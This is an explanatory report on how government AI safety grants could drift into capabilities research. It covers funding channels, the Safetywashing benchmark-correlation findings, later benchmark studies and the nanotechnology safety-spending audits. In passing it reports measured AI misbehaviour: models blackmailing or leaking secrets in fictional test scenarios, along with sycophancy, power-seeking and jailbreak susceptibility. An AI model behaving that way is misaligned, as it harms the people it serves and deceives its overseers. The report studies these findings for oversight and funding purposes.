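# How capabilities research can capture government funding for AI safety

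## What public AI safety funding is and what capturing it would mean

Governments fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). A legislature approves the money, a public body awards it as grants, and researchers in universities, charities and companies do the work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before release and also makes grants. In the United States, the bodies involved include the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing office in the Department of Commerce.

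The argument for publicly funding AI safety research is that companies will not do all of it themselves. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, accepts that firms fix failures that lose them customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. But Kraprayoon argues that firms have much less reason to study why large models develop unexpected abilities, or to prepare for accidents in which many AI agents interact and nobody is clearly liable. A safety grant should therefore pay for work that the market leaves out. The worry is that some of the money will instead pay for more capable AI, which the market already supplies in quantity.

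### The basic terms

AI safety research mainly aims to reduce harm from AI systems. It includes testing for dangerous behaviour, monitoring, robustness (keeping a system reliable under unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). For example, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of NSF and two private donors, funds a group at Princeton University that is developing technology to watch autonomous robots, such as self-driving cars, and intervene when safety requires it.

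Capabilities research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems better at tasks in general. One example is a training method that lets any model learn faster from the same data. A questionnaire in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) lists prediction, efficiency, scalability, reasoning and planning among the general capabilities. It also lists helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, even though much alignment work aims to improve those two.

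Safety research is defined by its aim and capabilities research by its effect, so one project can be both.

Differential progress is an improvement in safety beyond what general capability gains would have brought. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the example of anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate models tend to be better at this, so part of any improvement comes from greater accuracy. A group that improves anomaly detection without increasing accuracy has made differential progress. The paper also warns against treating safety and capabilities as opposed to each other, since greater capability reduces some hazards and worsens others.

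Capture occurs when researchers spend government money granted for safety on work that mainly advances capabilities, because that work is more appealing or profitable. Suppose an agency gives a university laboratory three years of funding to build a monitor that detects when a language model deceives its users. The work is slow and hard to publish. The laboratory spends the last two years on a method that improves the model's reasoning, because such papers are easier to publish at leading conferences and a company has offered to license the result.

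Drift is the gradual move of a whole programme from safety towards capabilities, whether or not anyone intends it. A programme might pay for tests of dangerous behaviour in its first round, for "reliability" in its second, and by its fourth mostly for agents that finish more of their tasks. Each call for proposals would differ only slightly from the last. Both of these cases are invented, and there is little direct evidence of capture in real AI programmes.

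### The path of the money

Public money passes through many offices before a researcher spends it, and the people in each have some freedom over what it is for.

A legislature can restrict money to a narrow purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft spending bill, would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and require it to spend at least $16.4 million of that on enforcing anti-subsidy and anti-dumping duties on Chinese goods. Such a clause is a ring-fence, a rule that a sum or share of a budget may serve only a stated purpose. Funding for an organisation can leave much more to officials. A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, and officials will decide how to divide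 a sum like that unless the law specifies it.

Ministries have several aims at once. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026) describes a package that includes both £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. A minister responsible for both growth and safety can ask the safety body to help with growth without moving any money between budget lines.

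The agency then divides its budget among programmes, and American legislators try to monitor how it does so. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, asks agencies to justify in detail any transfer between budget items and to file an operating plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. The statement does not concern AI, but it shows that this kind of oversight focuses on the dollar amounts of budget items, and a change of emphasis within an item does not alter its amount. Agencies can also move money without new legislation. Kraprayoon suggests that they could shift 5 to 10 per cent of existing AI research funds into security and assurance, and an agency with that freedom could presumably shift the money back.

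Programme managers choose topics and draft calls. In *Action*, a forum post about an NSF programme, Murphy (2022) shared an email from the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen telling colleagues that these officials "have incredible influence on the field". By her account, grantees had once coordinated their replies to an NSF request for ideas, which led the agency to pick disinformation as a topic for 2021, with $9 million in funding. She wanted to do the same for AI safety. Any organised group can use this tactic, including one that wants the topic to favour capabilities.

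The funding call states the purpose of the funding, but its wording may cover more research than its author intended. One of Kraprayoon's priorities is "advancing the science of AI scaling", the study of how models change as they grow. That knowledge could help a safety researcher foresee a dangerous ability, but it could also help a company plan its next model.

The Alignment Project, a British-led fund, received more than 800 applications. Reviewers made the first cut based on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Feasibility, innovation and a strong team would count just as much in favour of a capabilities proposal, so whether reviewers screen one out depends largely on how strictly they interpret "relevance".

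After that the grantee decides what happens from week to week. Students want papers and jobs, and a company partner may supply the models and computing power. In the research consortium Kraprayoon proposes, companies would contribute both and keep full rights to commercialize the results. They may well not join without these rights, but the rights also give them a reason to prefer projects that lead to something they can sell.

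Once results are published, other people can use them to improve capabilities, which is spillover. The grantee can also present a capability improvement as a safety improvement, which is safetywashing. Either can affect renewal, because officials deciding whether to extend a grant look at papers, benchmark scores and uptake. If capability gains have raised those numbers, the next call for proposals will probably be for similar work. A few captured grants could therefore cause a whole programme to drift towards capabilities research.

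### A test for capture

A charge of capture should meet three conditions together:

1. A government granted the money for safety.
2. The main effect of the work is on capabilities.
3. Appeal or profit explains the change.

The evidence for the first condition is in the text of the law, the call and the grant, which can differ. If the call already invited work on general performance, a grantee who delivers such work has done as asked, and the purpose changed earlier, when somebody wrote the call. Testing the second condition means estimating what the work did for safety beyond its effect on capabilities, which is difficult. The third is harder still to test because it concerns motives. A licence deal signed halfway through a grant would be good evidence, as would a record of reviewers marking down safety proposals for being dull. Without such evidence, an observer knows that the purpose changed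 but not why.

An open budget cut is not capture. The Trump administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 57 per cent for fiscal 2026, but FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that congressional negotiators settled on $8.8 billion, slightly less than the year before. If the requested cut had gone through, safety research might have lost a lot of money, but nobody would have spent that money on capabilities research under a safety label.

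An announced change of policy is not capture either. If a minister tells parliament that a safety institute will help industry from now on, money voted after that date is no longer money for safety, and voters and legislators can object. Political interference with a safety body is also a separate problem. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described how the White House removed the centre's new head after four days in April 2026. The removal may have damaged safety work, but the attraction of capabilities research does not explain it.

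A safety project that fails does not meet the second condition. If the deception monitor in the earlier example never works, the public has lost its money to the ordinary risk that research fails.

Real projects are often harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are using Alignment Project money to study an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will let developers predict and steer what training produces. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. The first condition clearly holds. The second depends on results still to come, and nothing in the project's description suggests the third, so for now the project is safety research that may also advance capabilities.

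### Two harms, and the sums involved

Capture can leave safety work undone because its money went elsewhere, and it can speed up capabilities. Either harm can occur without the other. A grant for irrelevant theory takes money from safety work but doesn't advance capabilities. Funding a good monitor does pay for safety work, but may also advance capabilities if the monitor helps a company train stronger agents.

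How large each harm could be depends partly on the size of the programmes, so the table gives recent British and American sums. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the British Budget included the £120 million for the AI Security Institute, and records £140 million for a unit that backs British AI companies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, counts more than £415 million for "AI security", but the table leaves this out because most of it pays for biosecurity and cyber-defence. For scale, the last row shows Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to build data centres over several years, including 2026. The Stargate figure comes from *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI*, a 2025 post by the company AE Studio.

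| Programme | Sum | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US, partly private money) | $10.9 million in grants | 2023 | NSF |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million for the year | Fiscal 2026 | FedScoop |
| CAISI under the House bill (proposal) | $20 million a year | July 2026 | FedScoop |
| Alignment Project (British-led, public and private partners) | £27 million in total | 2026 | AI Security Institute |
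| AI Security Institute (UK), additional money | £120 million | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| Stargate (private investment plan) | $500 billion over several years | January 2025 | *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* |

CAISI's annual budget is one fifty-thousandth of the planned spending on Stargate. If the centre spent its whole budget on capabilities research, its safety work would stop, but the direct effect on capabilities progress would be too small to notice. The loss of safety work therefore looks much more likely to matter than the faster capabilities progress. A small grant could still do serious harm by speeding up capabilities if it paid for an idea that companies had not had and then developed with their own money.

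### Who has voiced the worry, and who doubts it

This worry seems to have no standard statement. People have raised it mostly in comments, often just a few sentences long, on internet forums where AI safety researchers and their donors talk.

Some of the earliest versions of this objection were comments on Murphy's January 2022 post, which asked readers to help persuade NSF to adopt AI safety as a topic. Larks expected the grants to go to "existing academics in related fields who are able to reframe their research" as safety. Habryka wrote that everyone he had talked to who took government money seemed to regret it, and that funders like NSF had derailed nanotechnology by distorting its incentives. He called this a very rough outline and named no grantee, so it is testimony more than evidence. Murphy replied that some waste was worth accepting to get more good research, and asked whether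 a narrower topic, such as the interpretability of neural networks, would address the objection.

One commenter on the copy of *Action* posted to the forum LessWrong could not imagine any world in which AI safety research going mainstream would be bad. Another worried more about dangerous grants than pointless ones, and compared the dangerous ones to federally funded gain-of-function research, in which biologists give pathogens new properties to study them.

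The fullest argument came in July 2023 from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, in the discussion of his post *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*. He would rather the field had no money than public money. He expected public money to bring a flood of projects that were about alignment in name only, and he thought the people behind them would soon make up most of the field, set its standards of success and decide who got the next grants. He added that faster capabilities progress was a major reason he thought the net effect would be negative. One reader objected that machine learning is a huge field that still makes good progress even though, as far as he knew, it is largely publicly funded. But machine learning researchers can quickly see whether a model performs better, and better performance is capabilities progress. Their success with public money therefore does little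 to answer the worry that safety grants will also advance capabilities.

The claim closest to capture in the strict sense appears in a single comment under AE Studio's post. The company had argued that governments should support alignment research, partly because alignment techniques also make models perform better. The commenter replied that AI companies might take such subsidies by "misrepresenting capabilities works as safety work", and asked whether a government could tell the difference. In the research literature, *Safetywashing* (2024) comes closest. It describes how companies under public or regulatory pressure present capability advances as safety progress, and warns of a growing body of research that claims to address safety without making differential progress. It discusses the incentives of researchers and companies in general, and government grants are at most one example.

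Larks and Habryka mainly feared the first harm, a field full of work that misses the point, while Wentworth feared both. Much of their disagreement with the doubters is about whether a public funder can recognise good safety research. Wentworth thinks politicians cannot, and that they will either spend for political reasons or defer to whoever the field already regards as an expert. His critics answered that universities have long supported specialised work that no politician understands, and that private donors in AI safety also judge mostly by superficial signs.

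## Why safety progress is hard to tell apart from capability progress

Even an expert can fund a capability gain believing it to be a safety gain, because the same improvement often counts as both and can happen without anyone working on safety. A model with more factual knowledge makes fewer false statements. A model with better reading comprehension misinterprets fewer instructions, and it also scores higher on ethics tests because it can follow the scenario in each question.

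In a hypothetical case, a government funds a group to make language models more truthful. After two years, the group reports that its system answers 60 per cent of the questions in a standard test truthfully, up from 45 per cent. Over the same period, it replaced its original model with a newer and larger one, as most groups would. Some of the 15-point gain probably came from the new model, whose developer received no safety money. The group reported its results honestly, but an official reading the report cannot tell how much, if anything, the group's method contributed to the gain.

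Researchers mostly track such progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. They can therefore measure the overlap by checking whether models with greater general ability also get higher safety scores. Richard Ren and eleven colleagues, most of them at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, did this in *Safetywashing*.

### Measuring the overlap

Ren and colleagues first gave each model a single number for general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models (models with extra training to follow instructions and hold conversations) on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They arranged the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and normalised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely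 spread scores would not dominate.

The next step was principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The list of weights is the first principal component, PC₁. To get a model's capabilities score, one multiplies each of its normalised scores by the weight for that benchmark and adds up the results. For model *i*:

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

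Finally, they compared these scores with the results of each safety benchmark. Where necessary they reversed a benchmark so that higher always meant safer, for example by counting failed attacks on a model instead of successful ones. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models:

Capabilities correlation = corr (capabilities score, safety benchmark score), taken across models

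The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The paper reports it as a percentage, so 78.7% means 0.787.

A toy example with five models and two capability benchmarks shows the arithmetic.

| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | −1.5 | 35 | 70 |
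| B | 30 | 60 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 40 | −1.0 | 30 | 40 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 55 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 70 | 60 |

The maths scores have a mean of 40, the knowledge scores have a mean of 60, and both have a standard deviation of about 14.1. Model A's normalised scores are therefore −1.41 and −0.71. Because there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, the method weights each at 0.71, and A's capabilities score is 0.71 × (−1.41) + 0.71 × (−0.71) = −1.5. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.7, and the first component accounts for 85 per cent of the variance.

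For five models without ties, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. The truthfulness and capability rankings differ only in that A and C swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For resisted attacks, S is 22 and the correlation is −0.1. If a company released model E as the successor to D, it could advertise a rise in truthfulness from 55 to 70, though we would expect a similar rise from greater capability alone. We would not expect greater capability to improve resistance to attacks.

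### What the 2024 models showed

The first principal component explained 70.8 per cent of the variance in capability scores among the chat models and 78.3 per cent among 27 base models, which had not had the extra training for conversation. One number therefore summarises most of the differences in capability between the models. For base models, that number has a correlation of about 0.96 with the computing power used in training.

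Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low, and they give two reference points for judging how high a correlation is. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. A safety benchmark whose correlation with general capability is in that range is about as close to general capability as one capability test is to another.

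Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capabilities. The correlation was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations. It was 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY, two question sets common in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The table gives the main benchmarks with low or negative correlations among chat models.

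| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discrim-Eval | Decisions on matters such as loans vary less with age, sex or race | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs (English) | Less bias towards American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Confidence matches how often the model is right | 20.1% |
| RuLES Red Team | The model keeps to set rules when a user tries to trick it | 16.1% |
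| GCG | The model resists attack text found by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | The model resists attack prompts written by people | −31.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | The model avoids stereotyped guesses when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
| TAP | The model resists attack prompts written by another model | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | The model seeks less power in text adventure games | −46.1% |
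| Sycophancy | The model is less inclined to repeat the user's own view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, chemical | The model knows less that would help make chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | The model knows less that would help with cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biological | The model knows less that would help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Larger models tend to do worse on the benchmarks in the lower rows, so nobody can use those benchmarks to pass off a larger model as safety progress. The three WMDP results are unsurprising, because WMDP tests knowledge and counts correct answers as unsafe. A model that knows more will therefore score lower unless somebody has suppressed that knowledge. The sycophancy result is more informative, since nothing in the design of that test forces capable models to flatter people.

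A benchmark's subject doesn't reliably show how closely its scores correlate with general capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI tests what it does. Even within BBQ, a test of social bias, only one of the two halves correlates strongly with capability. In the ambiguous half, the text doesn't contain the answer, and the correct response is that it can't be determined. In the other half, the text does contain the answer, so the questions test reading comprehension. BBQ's designers included this half for comparison. Its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety metric for its Gemma models, according to Ren and colleagues.

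Even the choice of formula can decide the matter, as the case of calibration shows. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives 70 per cent confidence. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. If a model gives confidence *c* to a group of answers and gets a share *p* of them right, its score on that group is:

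(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy, and it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is 80% confident and right 90% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, rankings by Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with rankings by accuracy, compared with 20.1% for rankings by calibration error alone. An agency that used Brier scores to compare grantees working with different models would mostly be rewarding accuracy.

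These results cover open models from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o, which the team evaluated separately, already scored clearly higher than all of them. Several team members had helped build benchmarks in the study, but this doesn't seem to have tilted the results. Of the benchmarks they helped build, WMDP and MACHIAVELLI correlated negatively with capabilities, while ETHICS had a high positive correlation.

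### Does alignment with human preferences count as safety?

Much alignment work trains models to give the answers people prefer, which also makes products easier to sell. Two benchmarks measure the result. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 conversation questions by criteria meant to match human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Scores on both correlate with capability, at 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Some of the best base models scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models.

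Ren and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides before giving these figures. One argument for counting such work as safety is that a machine can do exactly what someone asked and still cause a disaster, as in the story of King Midas. If its instructions mention only some of the things people care about, it may push the others to extremes. Another is that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals do not, so it competently pursues the wrong thing. Supporters therefore distinguish what a system can do from how well people can direct it, and say alignment concerns only the second.

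Opponents reply that people prefer clever models, so training a model to satisfy preferences largely means making it cleverer. They add that these preferences mostly concern business tasks, such as completing code and summarising documents, which have little to do with human values. Preferences can also be a bad guide because people choose things they regret the next day, and some want to harm others.

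The team sided with the opponents and called many of the supporters' distinctions "distinctions without a difference". But their figures support a narrower conclusion, that MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena mostly measure general capability. A supporter of alignment research can accept this and still argue that neither test captures the failures that matter, such as a capable system pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The team concedes that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks do not capture them.

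A funder can't rely on the word "alignment" in a proposal to identify safety research. A project to detect when a model conceals its aims can reasonably be called safety research, but one that measures its success by votes in Chatbot Arena would probably produce much the same result under a capabilities grant.

### What a correlation cannot establish

A safety property can correlate highly with capability and still be important. adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, that safety researchers should leave highly correlated properties to capabilities researchers, since more capable models will improve on them anyway. But a rank correlation shows only how the models are ordered, not how well they perform. In the toy example, truthfulness has a 0.9 correlation with capability, but the best model fails 30 of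 100 questions. More capable successors may fix that in one year or in ten, and people will be relying on the models in the meantime. The post also acknowledges that a highly correlated benchmark may not capture the property it is supposed to measure.

A high correlation can even be a sign of success. *The Sweet Lesson*, another forum post, argues that good safety methods should work better as computing power grows. One of its examples is debate between AI assistants, where longer debates give the human judge more confidence that honesty is winning. adamk and colleagues partly agree. Their ideal is a training technique that makes as many safety properties as possible rise with capability. If researchers found such a technique and every developer adopted it, the correlations would go up because safety research had worked.

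A low correlation with capabilities doesn't make a safety benchmark good either, since a test that gave random scores would also have one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found significant shortcomings, both technical and in how the benchmarks connect to real risks. If a funder simply favoured low correlations, applicants could satisfy it with tests that measure very little.

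The correlation also does not show why safety and capability rise together. In a comment on the post, a reader called shash42 pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given newer models more safety training. In that case, the correlation reflects how the industry happened to develop. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with more safety training.

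The paper's appendix supports this. Resistance to human-written jailbreaks had a correlation with capability of −79.2% among base models but only −31.4% among chat models. For the ambiguous half of BBQ, the correlation was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models. The questions were the same, so the training that turns a base model into a chat model probably explains much of the difference.

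adamk accepted most of this in the replies to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. The correlations are not causal, adamk wrote, and they depend on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. The team does not claim that they will hold for more capable models or after new safety techniques arrive. They are a practical starting point for researchers and funders who want to know which safety problems will persist as models grow. adamk also thought the method made most sense for models that share the same training techniques, or even the same family. That is a large concession, because the published figures pool chat models from many developers.

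The commenter nostalgebraist raised a different problem, arguing that safetywashing depends on how much a safety score rises when capability rises. If all models score between 50 and 52 on a safety test, their ranking may follow capability perfectly, but no company could advertise a two-point gain. adamk largely agreed, and said that the effect of targeted safety work would usually be easy to see on such a test.

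The sample is also small. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to about 70%, by the usual approximation. The uncertainty is probably greater than that, since eight of the 26 are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5.

The most serious limit for judging grants is that a correlation across models does not show what one project caused. Suppose a team retrains model D from the toy example and raises its truthfulness score from 55 to 65 without changing its capability scores in maths and knowledge. This is differential progress. But D still ranks second of five in truthfulness, behind E, so the correlation stays at 0.9. A funder who screened out highly correlated benchmarks would have rejected this project even though it worked.

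Finding out what the team contributed requires comparing the same model with and without the new method and checking its capability scores both times. Ren and colleagues discuss this practice but doubt that it will last without enforcement. Early research on image recognition in poor conditions used measures that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the benchmark, as calibration error does by leaving out the accuracy term of the Brier score. Unlike a research field, a funder can at least require the comparison in the terms of a grant.

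### Measurements since 2024

Later studies use other benchmarks and methods, so none is a strict replication. In the largest, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Their main analysis used 48 benchmarks, leaving out those on which the models barely differed or the answers had formatting problems. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same safety label. The relation was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so the more capable models did worse. The findings held when the researchers separately analysed models released before and after October 2024.

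Accuracy scores on BBQ, a bias test, ranked models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. In one question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues add that this score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model.

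They also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed about which models were safest. This makes safety progress harder for a funder to judge, because a gain on one bias test may not show up on another. Part of the agreement between tests came from their format. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers agreed with one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. The team did not remove the influence of general ability before comparing the tests, which they name as a limitation.

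The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can depend heavily on which score is used and how many models are tested. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, on up to 22 models. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly labelled safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. This correlation was 0.85 when the researchers had tested nine models, and it fell as they added more.

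Neither score is reliable alone. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models with valid results. A program that always answered "safe" would get full marks on the harmless records, which is the score with the low correlation. Another of the four, AgentHarm, counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries it and fails, so a model can score as safe because it lacks the skill to complete the task.

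A correlation can also come from mixing unlike cases. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports results for ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher MMLU accuracy went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. Removing the average differences between models and between languages weakened the correlation to −0.03. Part of the original correlation came from languages such as English, in which the models both knew more and resisted more attacks than in Spanish or German. This is a reason not to read much into a raw correlation, but it does not refute the 2024 results, which concern the differences between models that the adjustment removes.

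Benchmarks that test how models behave, rather than what they know, have shown weak or negative correlations between safety and capability, as they mostly did in 2024. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously in fields such as cybersecurity, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and standing in Chatbot Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models tested and also among the most dangerous. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for models used in education, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability, but it covers only nine models. The Chinese general-purpose models led on safety and the three American ones were in the bottom four, so the figure may reflect who built the models.

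Wang and colleagues examined the developer's influence directly by putting models in fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. More capable models behaved worse across the first 21 models (−0.44), but the link was weak across 40 models (−0.16), and the difference between the two figures may be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety depending on which company had built them. This suggests that developers' choices can change a model's safety without changing its capability, which is the kind of change a safety grant is supposed to pay for, although the study had too few models per company to prove that any company's safety work caused the difference.

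## How existing research is relabelled as safety research

Relabelling means describing existing or planned work in a funder's terms without changing the work. For example, a laboratory that already plans to make AI agents better at long tasks can win safety funding by renaming the project "reliability". An agency can also claim to fund safety research by counting some of the grants it has already made towards a safety total.

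When an applicant relabels existing research as safety research, the relabelled project takes money from whichever safety project would otherwise have won the grant. This is a route to capture if the work mainly advances capabilities. When an agency relabels grants it has already made, no money moves, but legislators come to believe that safety research is better funded than it is, so they may see no need to increase funding. An agency could also reclassify projects to meet a quota for safety research. In 2008 Bart Gordon, chair of the House science committee, drafted a rule that at least 10 per cent of federal nanotechnology research money should go to environmental, health and safety research, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* (2008).

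Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a useful precedent because outside reviewers checked what the American government counted as safety research.

### The nanotechnology audits

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, coordinates the work of 25 federal agencies but has no research money of its own. Each agency picks its projects and reports its spending by category. One category covers environmental, health and safety risks, such as whether inhaled nanoparticles damage the lungs. The official definition of this category included only projects whose "primary purpose" was to understand and address such risks.

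The Initiative first estimated that agencies spent $100 million a year on risk research. Critics objected that this included work with no obvious bearing on risk, and in 2005 the Initiative applied stricter criteria and published a figure of $38.5 million without listing the projects. Maynard (2006), in *Nanotechnology*, compared that figure with an inventory that his organisation, the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, had compiled from the agencies' information. The inventory graded projects by relevance, and those graded "highly relevant" specifically studied the health or environmental risks of engineered nanomaterials. A looser grade also included studies of accidental nanoparticles, such as those in welding fumes, and projects that developed applications of nanotechnology.

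All the relevant projects together cost $30.6 million, fairly close to the official total. The highly relevant ones cost $10.8 million, about 1 per cent of federal spending on nanotechnology research. The gap was widest at NSF, where the official figure was $24 million and the highly relevant projects cost $2.5 million.

The inventory was incomplete because some agencies were slow to provide information, and it covered calendar year 2005, while the official figure covered the fiscal year that began that October. Maynard thought the gap was too large for either problem to explain. But he had an interest in showing that existing spending was low, because his report also called for the government to spend at least $100 million on highly relevant risk research over two years, which meant an extra $40 million a year.

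In *Nanotechnology* (2008), Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported milder findings. A GAO team examined 119 projects that five agencies had reported as safety research in fiscal 2006. The reviewers independently read abstracts or grant applications and judged whether each project's primary purpose was to study risk. They took doubtful cases back to the agencies and accepted the classification where officials could support it. They concluded that 22 projects, worth $6.5 million of the $37 million reported, did not have that primary purpose. NSF had funded 20 of these, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) the other two. The reviewers accepted every project from the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the standards agency NIST.

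Many of the failed projects explored how to use nanotechnology to filter water, clean up polluted soil or detect toxic gases. A better water filter is good for the environment, but building one does not show whether the particles in it are poisonous.

GAO traced the errors mostly to a change in the reporting form. Until 2004 the Initiative had a category for "nanoscale processes for environmental improvement", and many of the 22 projects began under it. The 2005 scheme had no such category, so programme managers moved the projects to the closest remaining one, safety. Nobody had told agencies how to split a project between categories, and the budget office reviewed totals instead of individual projects. The official total also left out 15 studies of possible health risks that the Food and Drug Administration had paid for out of its operating funds.

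By this account, most of the 22 projects were probably not cases of capture. The agency had funded the water filter, for example, openly for its actual purpose, and the safety label was added later, so no safety grant had been diverted to build it.

### The replies and what followed

The White House science office generally agreed with GAO's findings, but its director, John Marburger, wrote that the classification was open to "reasonable, different interpretations". He said agencies already had more guidance here than in perhaps any other area of federal research, and he disagreed that more would improve coordination. The health department thought GAO should have looked harder at whether risk research had enough money. NIST called the audit fair but wanted more recognition for its relevant work that the total left out. NSF, which had funded nearly all of the projects that failed GAO's review,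 neither agreed nor disagreed.

GAO recommended better guidance on what to report as safety research. The science office promised only to discuss this at future meetings, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

A second audit, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012), covered 236 projects at seven agencies in fiscal 2010. By then, reported safety spending across the Initiative had more than doubled, from about $38 million to $90 million. It was unclear whether 43 of the projects, or 18 per cent, were primarily directed at risk. The share is almost the same as in the first audit, but the finding is slightly weaker, because the first audit concluded that the projects it counted were not primarily directed at risk.

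The old explanation was less convincing by then, because the environmental category had been gone for five years. NSF officials told the auditors that they reported a project if it had "some relevance" to safety, a much looser test than whether safety was its primary purpose. NIOSH counted all its nanotechnology research as safety research, including work on new uses of nanotechnology, because its mission was to protect workers. Some projects were hard for anyone to classify. A study of a drug that contains nanoparticles may test both whether the drug is safe and whether it works, and the health department pointed out that the law requires regulators to weigh the two together.

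The table sets the reviews side by side, in millions of dollars.

| Review | Period reviewed | Reported as safety | Passed the test | NSF, reported | NSF, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynard | 2005 | 38.5 | 10.8 | 24.0 | 2.5 |
| GAO, first audit | Fiscal 2006 | 37.0 | 30.5 | 21.1 | 14.7 |
| GAO, second audit | Fiscal 2010 | 91.4 | 76.0 | 27.1 | 17.1 |

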